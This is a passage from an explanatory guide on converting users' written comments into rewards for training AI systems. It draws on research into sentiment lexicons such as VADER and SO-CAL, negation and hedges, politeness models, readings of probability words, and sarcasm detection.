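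SO-CAL also has a rule for comments on things that didn't happen. If a clause contains "would", "should", "could", "if" or a similar marker, the program ignores the evaluative words in that clause, so "This should have been a great movie" scores 0. It would also ignore the "good" in "a good one would be shorter". But the rule discards some real opinions. Taboada and colleagues mention a reviewer who sincerely praises a film by saying it "could be one of the best of the holiday season".

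SO-CAL also gives repeated words less weight. The second "excellent" in a review counts for half its value and the third for one third, because a writer who keeps using the same word probably has little to add. This seems a sensible precaution for rewards, though it would undercount the praise of a user who checks four functions and calls each one good, since each "good" is about a different function.

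### Measuring what modifiers do

Both programs rely on assumptions about how "not" or "very" changes the word that follows. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, tested such assumptions by asking people to judge phrases directly. They used 3,207 terms: 1,621 single words and 1,586 phrases, such as "would be very easy", built with 64 different modifiers.

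They used best-worst scaling instead of ratings on a scale, because raters find it hard to stay consistent over many items and often use only part of the range. Each question shows four terms and asks which is the most positive and which the most negative. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of terms, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A term's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Each term appeared in about eight questions and ten people answered each question, so a score rests on roughly 80 judgments. A term chosen as best in 50 of the 80 and as worst in 6 would score 0.55, close to the 0.556 that "good" received.

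Individual answers varied, with 80% matching the most common answer to the question, but the scores were very stable. When the researchers split the answers into two halves and scored each separately, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. They also calculated that the smallest difference people can reliably perceive is 0.069, the gap at which clearly more than half of the judgments favour the higher term. "Easy", at 0.598, is therefore not noticeably more positive than "good", whereas "better", at 0.486, is just noticeably less positive.

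These are the average changes when a modifier precedes a word:

| Modifier | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| negators ("not", "never", "will not") | −0.926 | +0.791 |
| modals ("might", "could be") | −0.317 | +0.238 |
| degree adverbs ("very", "fairly"), size of change only | 0.201 | 0.166 |

SO-CAL's shift of 4 points for negators is about the right size compared with the measured averages. It is 40% of the distance from −5 to +5, and the average measured shifts are 46% and 40% of the distance from −1 to 1, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

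A fixed shift ignores the variation around the average. Negation moved strong words further than weak ones, but much less than reversing the sign would. The effect also depended on the negator. "Will not be" lowered positive words by 1.066 on average, and "never" by only 0.650. Even the same negator could affect similar words quite differently. "Easy", "good" and "better" have nearly the same score, but "never easy" scored −0.112, "never good" −0.542 and "never better" +0.666. A rule based only on a word's score has to treat the three almost alike. VADER's factor of −0.74 reverses the sign and keeps about three-quarters of the strength, so it has the same limitation.

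VADER scores "not very good" below "not good", while SO-CAL scores it above. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, "not very" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.961 on average, and plain "not" lowered them by 0.959. The averages cover different sets of words, so the match may be partly luck, but they don't support either program's ordering.

Modals made positive words less positive and negative words less negative. "Would have been" had the largest effect on positive words, at −0.491. Among single words, "can" had the smallest, at −0.208. VADER ignores modals, so "a table would have been good" scores the same 0.440 as "the table is good". SO-CAL's rule of ignoring the evaluative word is roughly right for "would have been good", since subtracting the average effect of 0.491 from the 0.556 score for "good" leaves almost nothing, but it is much too severe for "can be good".

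Degree adverbs had small effects, and for more than a third of the phrases the change was too small for people to notice. "Highly" was the only intensifier that clearly and consistently strengthened positive words. "Certainly", for example, raised "important" by about 0.21 but lowered "hope" by about 0.31. VADER's list omits several words that consistently weakened praise, including "too", "fairly", "relatively" and "probably". It includes "less", but only as a mild reducer, so "less good" still gets a positive score of 0.383. People treated "less" almost as a negation, and it lowered positive words by 0.835.

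"Very" may still matter to a reward, even though "very good" and "good" have similar best-worst scores. Those scores reflect how often people prefer one phrase to another in a list that runs from "severe" to "favor", whereas a user choosing between two drafts might care a great deal about the difference between "good" and "very good". The perceptible difference of 0.069 also applies only to this scale, so a builder can't use it for VADER scores. The study does establish that assigning each modifier a single number won't work, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that programs should learn these effects from data.

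### From sentiment scores to rewards

The robot game described earlier used VADER as its word-list program, and Sumers and colleagues published enough examples to check the arithmetic. The second column shows the total *s*, calculated by dividing each published score by the scaling factor of 30 and working backwards.

| Teacher's message | Total | Score | What the score applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
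| "Keep it up excellent" | 2.7 | +17 | the objects the robot just collected |
| "Not a good move" | −1.4 | −10 | the objects the robot just collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | 2.7 | +17 | the objects in the top left corner |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 1.9 | +13 | blue squares |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | −2.5 | −16 | yellow objects |

"Not a good move" scores 1.9 × −0.74, as the rules require, and "I think" does not weaken the −2.5 for "bad". The third message scores +17, although "better" should be worth about as much as "good", which would give +13. The only candidate for the additional 0.8 needed to reach +17 is "top", which the program apparently counts as mild praise even though here it names a corner of the map. If so, "top left" alone would score about +6, but Sumers and colleagues give it as an example of a message with no explicit sentiment.

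A larger problem is that the message criticises the robot for going to the wrong corner, so a system that attached +17 to what the robot had just done would reward the mistake. Sumers and colleagues avoided this by working out what each message was about before using its score. They distinguished three kinds of feedback. Evaluative feedback ("good job") is about the route the robot took, imperative feedback ("you should have gone top left") is about something it could have done, and descriptive feedback ("pink is good") is about a feature of the objects. They used a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages to tell the three kinds apart, and simple text patterns to pick out the corners, colours and shapes. In games between two humans, 63% of the rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative. Teachers tended to begin with descriptive feedback and move to evaluative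 feedback as the learner improved.

The next step is a regression, which looks for object values that would explain the scores. For each message the system assumes

score = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + noise,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the unknown values of the types of object, such as pink squares, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are each type's share of whatever the message was about. The system starts out believing that every value is near 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and updates this belief after each message.

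Suppose the robot collects three pink squares and two yellow circles, giving shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent". With the published settings, the estimate for pink squares rises from 0 to 18.9 and the one for yellow circles to 12.6. It is still unclear which of them pleased the teacher. Then the teacher adds "I think Yellow is bad", which spreads −16 over the three yellow shapes. The estimate for yellow circles falls to −2.2. The one for pink squares rises to 28.2, although the second message doesn't mention pink, because if the earlier praise wasn't for the yellow circles, it must have been for the pink squares. A single reward for the whole route can't separate the two on its own.

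An estimate of 28 is far too high as a measurement, since no object in the game was worth more than 10 points, but this does no harm because the robot only uses the estimates to find the best route. Multiplying the scores by 30 does affect the robot's choices, because it acts on a random draw from its beliefs rather than on its best estimates. A larger factor spreads the estimates further apart without changing their order or the uncertainty around them, so the robot follows that order more consistently. Trial and error was a reasonable way to choose the factor, but the value that works best in this game can't be assumed to work best elsewhere.

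They compared three learners. The "literal" one works as just described. The "pragmatic" one also treats neutral messages as approval and marks down whatever a message leaves out, using a second update with a score of −30. The third is a small neural network that uses no word list. It learned to predict the object values directly from the message and the robot's route, using 388 rounds from 98 human teachers. The researchers swapped colours and shapes to produce 36 versions of each round.

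Another 148 people then taught the three learners live. The neural network earned 35.0% of the best possible score, the literal learner 34.7%, the pragmatic learner 42.8% and the humans 44.3%. The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The data showed no clear difference between the network and the literal learner, so the network did about as well without any word values as the literal learner did with VADER's 7,500. The pragmatic learner's improvement came from assumptions about why people say some things and leave others out.

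A second test gave the learners messages drawn at random from all the human teachers. Here the network beat the literal learner, which suggests that it coped badly with any one teacher's habits and benefited from variety. The network also mishandled negative descriptions like "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data. The pragmatic learner reached 58.2% with only descriptive messages (remarks about what makes the work good or bad), 50.4% with only evaluative ones (verdicts on the whole) and 31.7% with only imperative ones.

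This design is hard to apply to essays or programs. The game had nine types of object, and a short list of patterns could recognise the words for all of them. An essay has no such list of parts. If a builder attaches the sentiment score to the whole answer instead, "a table would have been better" counts as praise for an answer without a table.

### What came after word lists

Better word values would not solve some of these problems. In his survey *Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2020) gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which expresses frustration without an openly negative word. The survey describes a shift towards neural networks and transfer learning. In transfer learning, developers train a model on a large amount of general text, then adapt it to a task such as sentiment analysis with a smaller set of labelled examples. Such a model can learn that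 "never better" is praise without anyone writing a rule for it. The change was gradual, and several of the best systems in research competitions up to 2018 still used large word lists as part of their input. Large language models have since gone further, because a builder can describe the task to them in words and supply the user's request along with the comment.

VADER is still easy to install and needs very little computing power, though ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the last change to the original code as March 2024. A builder with millions of old comments might reasonably use it to find the angry ones. For rewards, the phrases it scores wrongly may be more useful than its scores, because they make a quick first test for whatever scorer replaces it. These phrases include "It is kind of bad", "not great", "never better", "the tests are not good" after "the code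 is good", and "a good one would be shorter".

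## Separating doubt and politeness from the verdict

VADER ignores the "I think" in "I think the code is good", and it would score "The naming could perhaps be better" as praise. Linguists call expressions such as "somewhat", "I think" and "perhaps" hedges. Hedges serve three different purposes in comments on someone's work, and each purpose needs its own rule for converting the comment into a number.

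| Comment | What the hedge does | What the conversion should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The summary is somewhat good" | lowers the degree | lower the value |
| "I think the summary is good" | marks doubt | keep the value and lower its weight |
| "The summary could perhaps be clearer" | softens a criticism | score it lower than the words suggest, at full weight |

### Degree, doubt and tact

In the early 1970s, the linguist George Lakoff described hedges as words that make things fuzzy. One of his examples was "sort of". It is false that a robin is sort of a bird, since it simply is one, but the phrase is about right for a penguin. In 1982 Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how doctors talk to each other, distinguished two kinds of hedge. Approximators blur the claim itself, as in "his feet were sort of blue". Oxford Lifelong Learning's *Textual Example* puts the "somewhat" of "somewhat less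 convincing" in this class. Shields, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue", reduce the speaker's commitment to the claim without making the claim less definite.

A rough test of whether a hedge changes the verdict or only expresses doubt is whether a completely certain speaker could still use it. Someone who has timed a program can call it "somewhat slow", but she has no reason to say "I think it's slow" unless she is being polite.

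Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed in the 1970s and 1980s, explains why a speaker might soften criticism. In the theory, criticism threatens a person's "face", or public self-image. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) lists the theory's four options for a speaker with something unwelcome to say. A user who dislikes the end of an essay could be direct ("The ending is weak"), affirm the writer ("Lovely opening, and the ending could match it"), minimise the imposition ("Could the ending perhaps be a little stronger?") or only hint ("I had to read the ending twice"). The hint contains no evaluative word to score. The choice depends on the power and social distance between the two people and on how much the speaker is asking for.

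*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) found that people rated requests containing hedges as more polite, and requests with "could" or "would" as more polite than those with "can" or "will". So a hedge like "perhaps" can express either doubt or politeness.

### A lower value or a lower weight

The regression from the robot game shows why doubt should change the weight of a comment and leave its value alone. Suppose a learner wants to estimate the quality of one piece of code on the game's scale. It starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. A user writes "I think the code is good", which VADER scores at 0.440, or 13.2 after multiplying by 30. The learner's new belief is

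mean = score × 25 / (25 + noise variance),

variance = 25 × noise variance / (25 + noise variance).

The noise variance measures how far a score tends to stray from the true value. Sumers and colleagues used 0.5 for every message, a figure they chose by trying several. Here are three ways to treat the hedge:

| Treatment | Score | Noise variance | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore it | 13.2 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 0.49 |
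| lower the weight | 13.2 | 25 | 6.6 | 12.5 |
| halve the value | 6.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.49 |

The second and third treatments give almost the same mean, but halving the value leaves the learner's estimate of 6.5 with as little uncertainty as its estimate of 12.9 would have had after an unhedged comment. The learner therefore assigns high confidence to the code being mediocre, even though the user expressed doubt.

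The mistake of halving a hedged comment's value shows up when more comments arrive. If a second user writes "The code is good", without a hedge, the learner's estimate rises to 12.9 if it lowered the weight of the first comment, but only to 9.8 if it halved the value. With halving, a firm "good" and a hesitant "good" together count for less than the firm one alone. If twenty users all write "I think the code is good", the weighted estimate rises to 12.6, while the halved one stays at 6.6 however many people agree.

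How the robot handles doubt also affects what it tries next, because it chose actions using random draws from its beliefs. If offered an alternative known to be worth 8 points, a robot with the weighted belief would still pick the doubtful option about 35% of the time and might discover that this option was worth 13. A robot with the halved value would pick it about 1% of the time.

Most training methods don't keep track of variance, but it still matters whether a hedge lowers a comment's value or its weight. The earlier comment had a value of 0.6, which is an advantage of +0.2 over the average reward of 0.4. Halving the value because of an "I think" gives 0.3 and an advantage of −0.1, so training makes the answer less probable even though the user approved of it. Halving the weight gives an advantage of +0.1, so training still makes the answer more probable, but by a smaller amount. Someone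 training a reward model can instead weight each comment in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance.

The figures in the table would make a plain comment count fifty times as much as a hedged one, which is probably far too much. A builder can measure the right ratio by asking a sample of users to go back and rate the same outputs carefully. If plain comments typically miss the careful rating by 2 points and hedged ones by 4, the noise variances are 4 and 16, so a plain comment should count four times as much.

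Doubt about a yes-or-no matter, however, does belong in the reward value. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a user writes "this is probably right" and means a 70% chance, the expected reward is 0.7. The builder therefore needs to know what probability the user had in mind.

### What people mean by "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has fixed definitions for such words. Verma, Howgego and Padma list "very likely" as more than 90%, "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public reads them that way, studying students and others at one university in 2009,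 a representative sample of Americans in 2012 and people in some two dozen countries in 2014. Readers took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average.

The 2014 study surveyed more than 10,000 people. Only 27% read the phrases as the IPCC intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, and giving people the numbers raised that to just 40%. Readings were too low for the likely events and too high for the unlikely ones. Some of this is bound to happen near the end of a scale, because a reader can overshoot 10% by up to 90 points but undershoot it by only ten. Even so, an average of 41% means many readers were far from the definition.

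"Possible" is even vaguer. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to keep its seven phrases but move their boundaries to match how the public reads them, and to remove the overlaps. A builder should similarly ask users what they mean by "probably" before assigning it a number. This corrects for the average reading, but individuals will still differ, which is another reason to give hedged comments less weight.

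Converting a phrase to a probability also loses part of its meaning. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". Readers thought there was less scientific consensus behind the outcomes described negatively. A user who calls an answer "unlikely to be right" may therefore seem more dismissive than one who gives it "a small chance", even if both would give the same percentage.

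### How language models read the same words

A language model used as a scorer also has to interpret expressions of uncertainty. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The sentences used 14 uncertainty expressions, and readers could not know whether the statements were true. Seven of the ten models agreed with the human answers better than individual people did. The best, Google's Gemini, matched a randomly chosen person's answer 25.4% of the time, against 17.6% for a typical participant. The models did this by staying close to the most common human reading, so their answers varied much less than people's.

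The results were worse when the statements were trivia that a model could check against its own knowledge. Although the question was still how sure the speaker was, the six best models gave answers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and 49.5 points lower for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. In a reward system, if a user writes "it's possible the date is wrong", a scorer that takes the date to be right would underestimate how likely the user thinks an error is, and the reward would partly reflect the scorer's opinion instead of the user's.

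In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 newer models on 11 probability expressions and compared the models' answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the right order but gave most of them higher probabilities than people do. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but didn't remove the upward shift.

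Each model also turned numbers into phrases and, when asked separately, turned the phrases back into numbers. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and the small model Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average miss of 25, and four of the models did worse. A builder can run this check on any scorer with little effort.

Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, with no speaker and no statement, so their results don't show whether newer models still mix their own opinions into their reading of the speaker. To find out, a builder could attach the same hedge to true and false claims and see whether the scorer's reading changes.

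### Why "not terrible" may mean terrible

Politeness affects the value, because a polite speaker may choose words that fit better work than the work in question. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. For each thing she could say, Ann works out

utility = *a* × information + *b* × kindness + *c* × appearance − effort,

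and the higher the utility, the more likely she is to say it. Information is the logarithm of the probability that Bob would assign to her true opinion after hearing her. Kindness is the rating he would expect, in hearts from 0 to 3. Appearance measures how strongly he would conclude that she has the mix of honesty and kindness she wants to project. Effort increases with the number of words.

This example uses invented numbers and covers only the first two goals, leaving out effort. Ann thinks the poem deserves 0 hearts. She gives information a weight of *w* and kindness a weight of 1 − *w*.

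| Ann's words | Chance Bob guesses 0 hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Utility, *w* = 0.5 | Utility, *w* = 0.38 | Utility, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 80% | 0.2 | **−0.01** | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| "not terrible" | 10% | 1.7 | −0.30 | **0.18** | 0.50 |
| "amazing" | 1% | 2.9 | −0.85 | 0.05 | **0.65** |

If Ann cares equally about both goals, she tells the blunt truth, and if she cares mostly about kindness, she lies. She uses the indirect phrase only when *w* is between about 0.34 and 0.42. The third goal gives her another reason to use it. A blunt critic would have said "terrible" and a flatterer "amazing", so "not terrible" suggests someone who cares about both honesty and kindness.

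Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios covering every combination of four levels of quality and three goals: to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. They completed Ann's reply by choosing "was" or "wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As the researchers had predicted, when the goal was to be both, participants used more negation the worse the work was.

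The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% without the appearance goal and 83% with information alone. Such figures can look high because people rarely picked some options, but a comparison that penalises extra complexity also favoured the full model, by a factor of at least 50,000 over the next best. When people were told to be both informative and kind, the estimated weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance. When they were told only to be informative, the weights were 0.02 for kindness and 0.62 for appearance. If this carries over to product feedback, users who are asked to be frank will still manage how they come across.

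In an earlier experiment on listeners, reported in *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) told 35 people what a speaker had said about a performance and whether the speaker was trying to be honest, nice or mean. Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion on a five-heart scale. They inferred a lower opinion from praise when the speaker was trying to be nice than when the speaker was trying to be honest, but they interpreted "bad" the same way in both cases. This suggests that a scorer should mark down polite users' praise but leave their plain criticism unadjusted.

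The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the importance of negation. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) reused the scenarios but collected free-form responses from people and language models. Of 1,248 responses, 527 described the work with an adjective, as in the earlier study, and only 35 of those used negation. In eight experiments with 4,143 people, Clelland found that speakers delivering uncertain, threatening news tended to be subtly indirect instead of adding a word like "possibly". A scorer that looks only for hedge words will therefore miss much of the softening. For example, "Some of the metaphors were tricky to understand" can be a verdict on a whole poem.

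Critiques written by language models need their own correction. Zhao and Hawkins found that models sometimes softened their wording even when asked only to inform, while people given that task often chose "was bad". Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model to several commercial systems. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the systems' estimated goal weights more than they changed people's. A builder who rewrites the critic's instructions should therefore expect the same words to indicate different verdicts than before.

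None of these experiments had people comment on an AI system's work. Politeness theory gives some reason to expect less softening in such comments, since a program has no self-image to protect, but users may keep their habits, and paid raters may know that a manager will read what they write. Conventions about directness also differ between countries. The correction for politeness could be close to zero in one product and large in another, and comparing comments with private ratings of the same outputs would show how large it should be.

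### One phrase, two jobs

When "I think" or "possibly" comes with a criticism, it may express doubt, tact or both. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, showed that readers allow for this. They gave 112 students statements containing "possibly" or "probably". Some were neutral, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and others were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have probably made a big mistake". The students judged how well each probability from 10% to 100% fitted what the speaker had in mind. These are the medians of the best-fitting values:

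| Word | Neutral statement | Criticism or imposition |
|---|---|---|
| possibly | 55% | 74% |
| probably | 66% | 85% |

All the criticisms and impositions began with "you" or "your" and none of the neutral statements did, which may account for some of the difference.

A larger study, *Tactful or Doubtful?*, avoided that problem by changing only the bad news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia or deafness soon. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common. Participants gave the probability they thought the doctor had in mind, then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful.

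| | Share who chose tact | Average if doubt | Average if tact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Within each reading, people gave nearly the same numbers for both conditions, but the number of people who chose each reading changed. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. Because participants gave their numbers first, some may have picked "tact" afterwards to justify a high number. Still, the pattern is consistent with "possibly" having two meanings and the seriousness of the news helping people decide between them.

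A scorer can handle the ambiguity in the same way, by estimating how likely each reading is. Suppose a user writes "I think the second paragraph is bad", which scores −16 on the game's scale. If "I think" expresses doubt, with a noise variance of 25, the learner's estimate is −8. If it is only tact, it should have no effect, and the estimate is −15.7. With a 60% chance of tact, the combined estimate is −12.6, with a variance of about 19.5. This variance is higher than under either reading alone because it includes the uncertainty about which reading is right.

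The context can change that 60%. A hedge is more likely to be tact when it accompanies criticism rather than praise, and when the speaker is in a position to know. In the robot game, the teachers could see the objects' values, so "I think Yellow is bad" can't have expressed much doubt, and it probably did little harm that VADER didn't account for "I think". A user who says "I think" about a legal citation she hasn't looked up is more likely to be expressing doubt. But if she begins every comment that way, the phrase is weak evidence about this one.

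Language models may need help telling doubt from politeness. When experts checked a model's analysis of polite language for *T-FIX* (2025), they agreed with it about "please" and "thank you", but found that it too often counted "I think", "maybe" and "could you" as politeness. A scorer with that tendency would give full weight to comments from people who were unsure. A builder who controls the feedback form can avoid some of the guesswork by asking users separately how sure they are.

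## Detecting sarcasm and exaggeration

A scorer that misses sarcasm gets the sign of a reward wrong, whereas mishandling a hedge affects only the size. For example, "oh, brilliant" about a program that has just crashed looks like strong praise. Word lists are almost no help, since VADER includes only one sarcastic idiom, "yeah right". *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that sentiment programs do significantly worse on sarcastic tweets than on others.

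### Why the errors gather on failures

Users will mostly write sarcastic praise about outputs that failed, because failures give them something to mock. Suppose a system produces 100 successes and 100 failures and receives one comment on each. The scorer gives praise +1 and criticism −1. If no one is sarcastic, successes average +1 and failures −1, a gap of 2. If 40 of the comments on failures are sarcastic and the scorer counts them as praise, failures average (40 − 60) / 100 = −0.2 and the gap shrinks to 1.2. The figure of 40 is invented, and a builder would have to estimate the real one by reading a sample of comments on known failures.

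A scorer that misread 20% of all comments at random would produce the same gap, with averages of +0.6 and −0.6, but misreading sarcasm does more harm. Suppose a cautious policy always gives a mediocre answer worth 0, while a bold one succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise fails. On correct scores, the bold policy has the higher average when *p* exceeds one half. Random errors don't change that threshold because they shrink the average scores for success and failure equally. With the sarcasm misread, the bold policy averages *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), which is above 0 when *p* exceeds one sixth. Training would then prefer a bold policy that fails four times out of five to the cautious one.

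Group normalisation doesn't correct the error when sarcasm is scored as praise. If four answers all fail and the user sarcastically calls one of them "perfect", the rewards are +1, −1, −1 and −1. The mocked answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the mocked answer had been the only one that worked.

### Reporting a fact or a feeling

People usually understand sarcasm and exaggeration, although both are literally false. The model of the bookshop customer can't explain this, because its speakers only say true things. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives the example of someone who says that a coffee cost "a million dollars". A listener concludes that the price was high and that the speaker is unhappy about it.

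Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, explain this by having the listener ask what the speaker wants to convey, which may be the price, her feeling about the price, or both. The listener's conclusion is

P(state, feeling | words) ∝ P(state) × P(feeling | state) × Σ P(goal) × P(words | state, feeling, goal),

where Σ adds up over the possible goals and ∝ means that the results need rescaling to total 1.

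The same calculation works for "This is the worst code ever". In this example with invented numbers, the code can be the worst possible, poor or fine, and the user can describe it in any of those three ways. She is equally likely to want to report a fact or express a feeling.

| State of the code | Mark out of 100 | Before the comment | Chance that such code annoys her | After "worst code ever" |
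|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst possible | 0 | 1% | 100% | 11% |
| poor | 30 | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| fine | 70 | 70% | 10% | 29% |

A user reporting a fact says "worst code ever" only when it is true. A user expressing annoyance picks her words by how strongly they would suggest annoyance to someone who took them literally. Those strengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6, so she says "worst code ever" 1/1.6 = 62.5% of the time, whatever the code is really like. The three states then get these weights:

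- worst possible: 0.01 × 1 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.625) = 0.0081
- poor: 0.29 × 0.5 × ½ × 0.625 = 0.0453
- fine: 0.70 × 0.1 × ½ × 0.625 = 0.0219

Dividing each by their total gives the last column of the table. The expected mark falls from about 58 to about 38, so a scorer that gave the comment the lowest possible score would be 38 marks too low. A plain "the code is poor" would have led the same listener to expect about 45. The exaggeration lowers the estimate by only 7 marks, but it raises the chance that the user is annoyed from 34% to 100%. A builder could record the annoyance as a number separate from the quality score. Reserving the lowest score for worse failures also lets the scorer rate a program that deletes the user's files below one with a clumsy loop.

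Kao and colleagues tested their model on 120 people, who read statements such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" and rated how likely various real prices were. The model's background knowledge came from other participants' ratings of how common each price was and how likely a buyer was to think it too expensive. After the researchers adjusted two settings, the model's interpretations had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A version that assumed speakers only wanted to convey the price interpreted the $1,000 kettle literally. In another experiment, 160 people were told both the real price and the price the buyer claimed. They thought buyers who exaggerated were more likely to find the item expensive than buyers who gave the true price.

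Language models may not interpret non-literal language as people do. Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* that models' interpretations diverged strikingly from people's. In *(RSA)^2* (2025), the listener works out whether the speaker is being literal, exaggerating or understating. A possible remedy is to have the scorer do the same before it gives a number.

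### When "terrible" means "amazing"

Exaggeration keeps the direction of the speaker's opinion, but irony reverses it. Kao and Goodman (2015) found in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* that the earlier model couldn't produce this reversal when it represented feelings only as positive or negative, because a speaker who wanted to express delight would have no reason to say "terrible".

They solved the problem by adding a second dimension, how strongly the speaker feels. "Terrible" and "amazing" both suggest strong feeling. A listener who sees bright sunshine and hears the weather called "terrible" therefore infers from the word that the speaker feels strongly, and from the sunshine that the feeling is positive. In the same way, calling a crashed program "brilliant" suggests strong feeling, and the crash makes it clear that the feeling is anger.

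To test this, Kao and Goodman showed 59 people nine photographs of weather, each with a comment containing one of five words from "terrible" to "amazing". Participants gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 out of 1 with one sunny photograph and 0.15 with one photograph of bad weather. They also judged what the speaker really thought of the weather and how she felt. The table shows how closely three models matched those judgments.

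| Model | Correlation for opinion of the weather | Correlation for positive or negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| ignores the words and uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| full model | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Ignoring the words worked far better than taking them literally. Ordinary comments are less misleading than this result implies, because the researchers paired words and pictures at random, which created many more mismatches than people meet in real life. But the result suggests that the situation is a better guide than the words when the two conflict. The full model did best because it used both the words and the situation. Its fitted weights were 0.3 for the goal of describing the weather, 0.3 for conveying the direction of the feeling and 0.4 for conveying its strength.

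### What authors meant and what readers saw

Researchers test sarcasm detectors on labelled texts, and the results depend heavily on who labelled them. A reward should reflect what the user thought, so the author's own label is the relevant one. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, and had them explain the sarcastic tweet and rephrase it plainly. Three other people then judged each tweet in the test set, and the majority view counted as the readers' label.

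| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author was sincere | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Researchers usually combine recall, the share of sarcastic tweets found (here 70%), and precision, the share of tweets called sarcastic that really were (here 55%), into a single score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The readers' F1 was 0.616. The best program scored only 0.364, and calling every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.32.

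The same program had scored 0.874 on tweets that researchers had collected using hashtags such as #sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy point out that hashtags may capture only sarcasm that needs a tag to be understood. None of the tweets in their own collection had such a tag. Readers also disagreed with many of the hashtags in an older dataset, where annotators who saw the tweets without their tags judged 58% of the tagged ones to be sincere.

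False alarms become a bigger problem when sarcasm is rare. About 19% of the iSarcasm test tweets were sarcastic. If 2% of a product's comments were sarcastic, readers with the same error rates would flag about 146 of every 1,000 comments, and only 14 of those would be sarcastic.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how sure people are. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduces a dataset in which authors and readers rated responses on a six-point scale. Ratings like these would let a builder check whether a scorer assigns lower confidence to comments people disagree about.

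### How well programs detect sarcasm

Two public competitions show how well systems detected sarcasm before large language models became dominant. In 2018 the organisers collected tweets by hashtag and then removed the hashtags. *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) reports that the best of 43 teams reached an F1 of 0.71. The 2022 competition, run by Abu Farha and colleagues, used labels from the people who wrote the texts, and the best scores were 0.605 for English and 0.563 for Arabic. Teams were also given pairs consisting of a sarcastic text and a plain version by the same writer. The best team identified the sarcastic text 87% of the time in English, compared with 50% for guessing.

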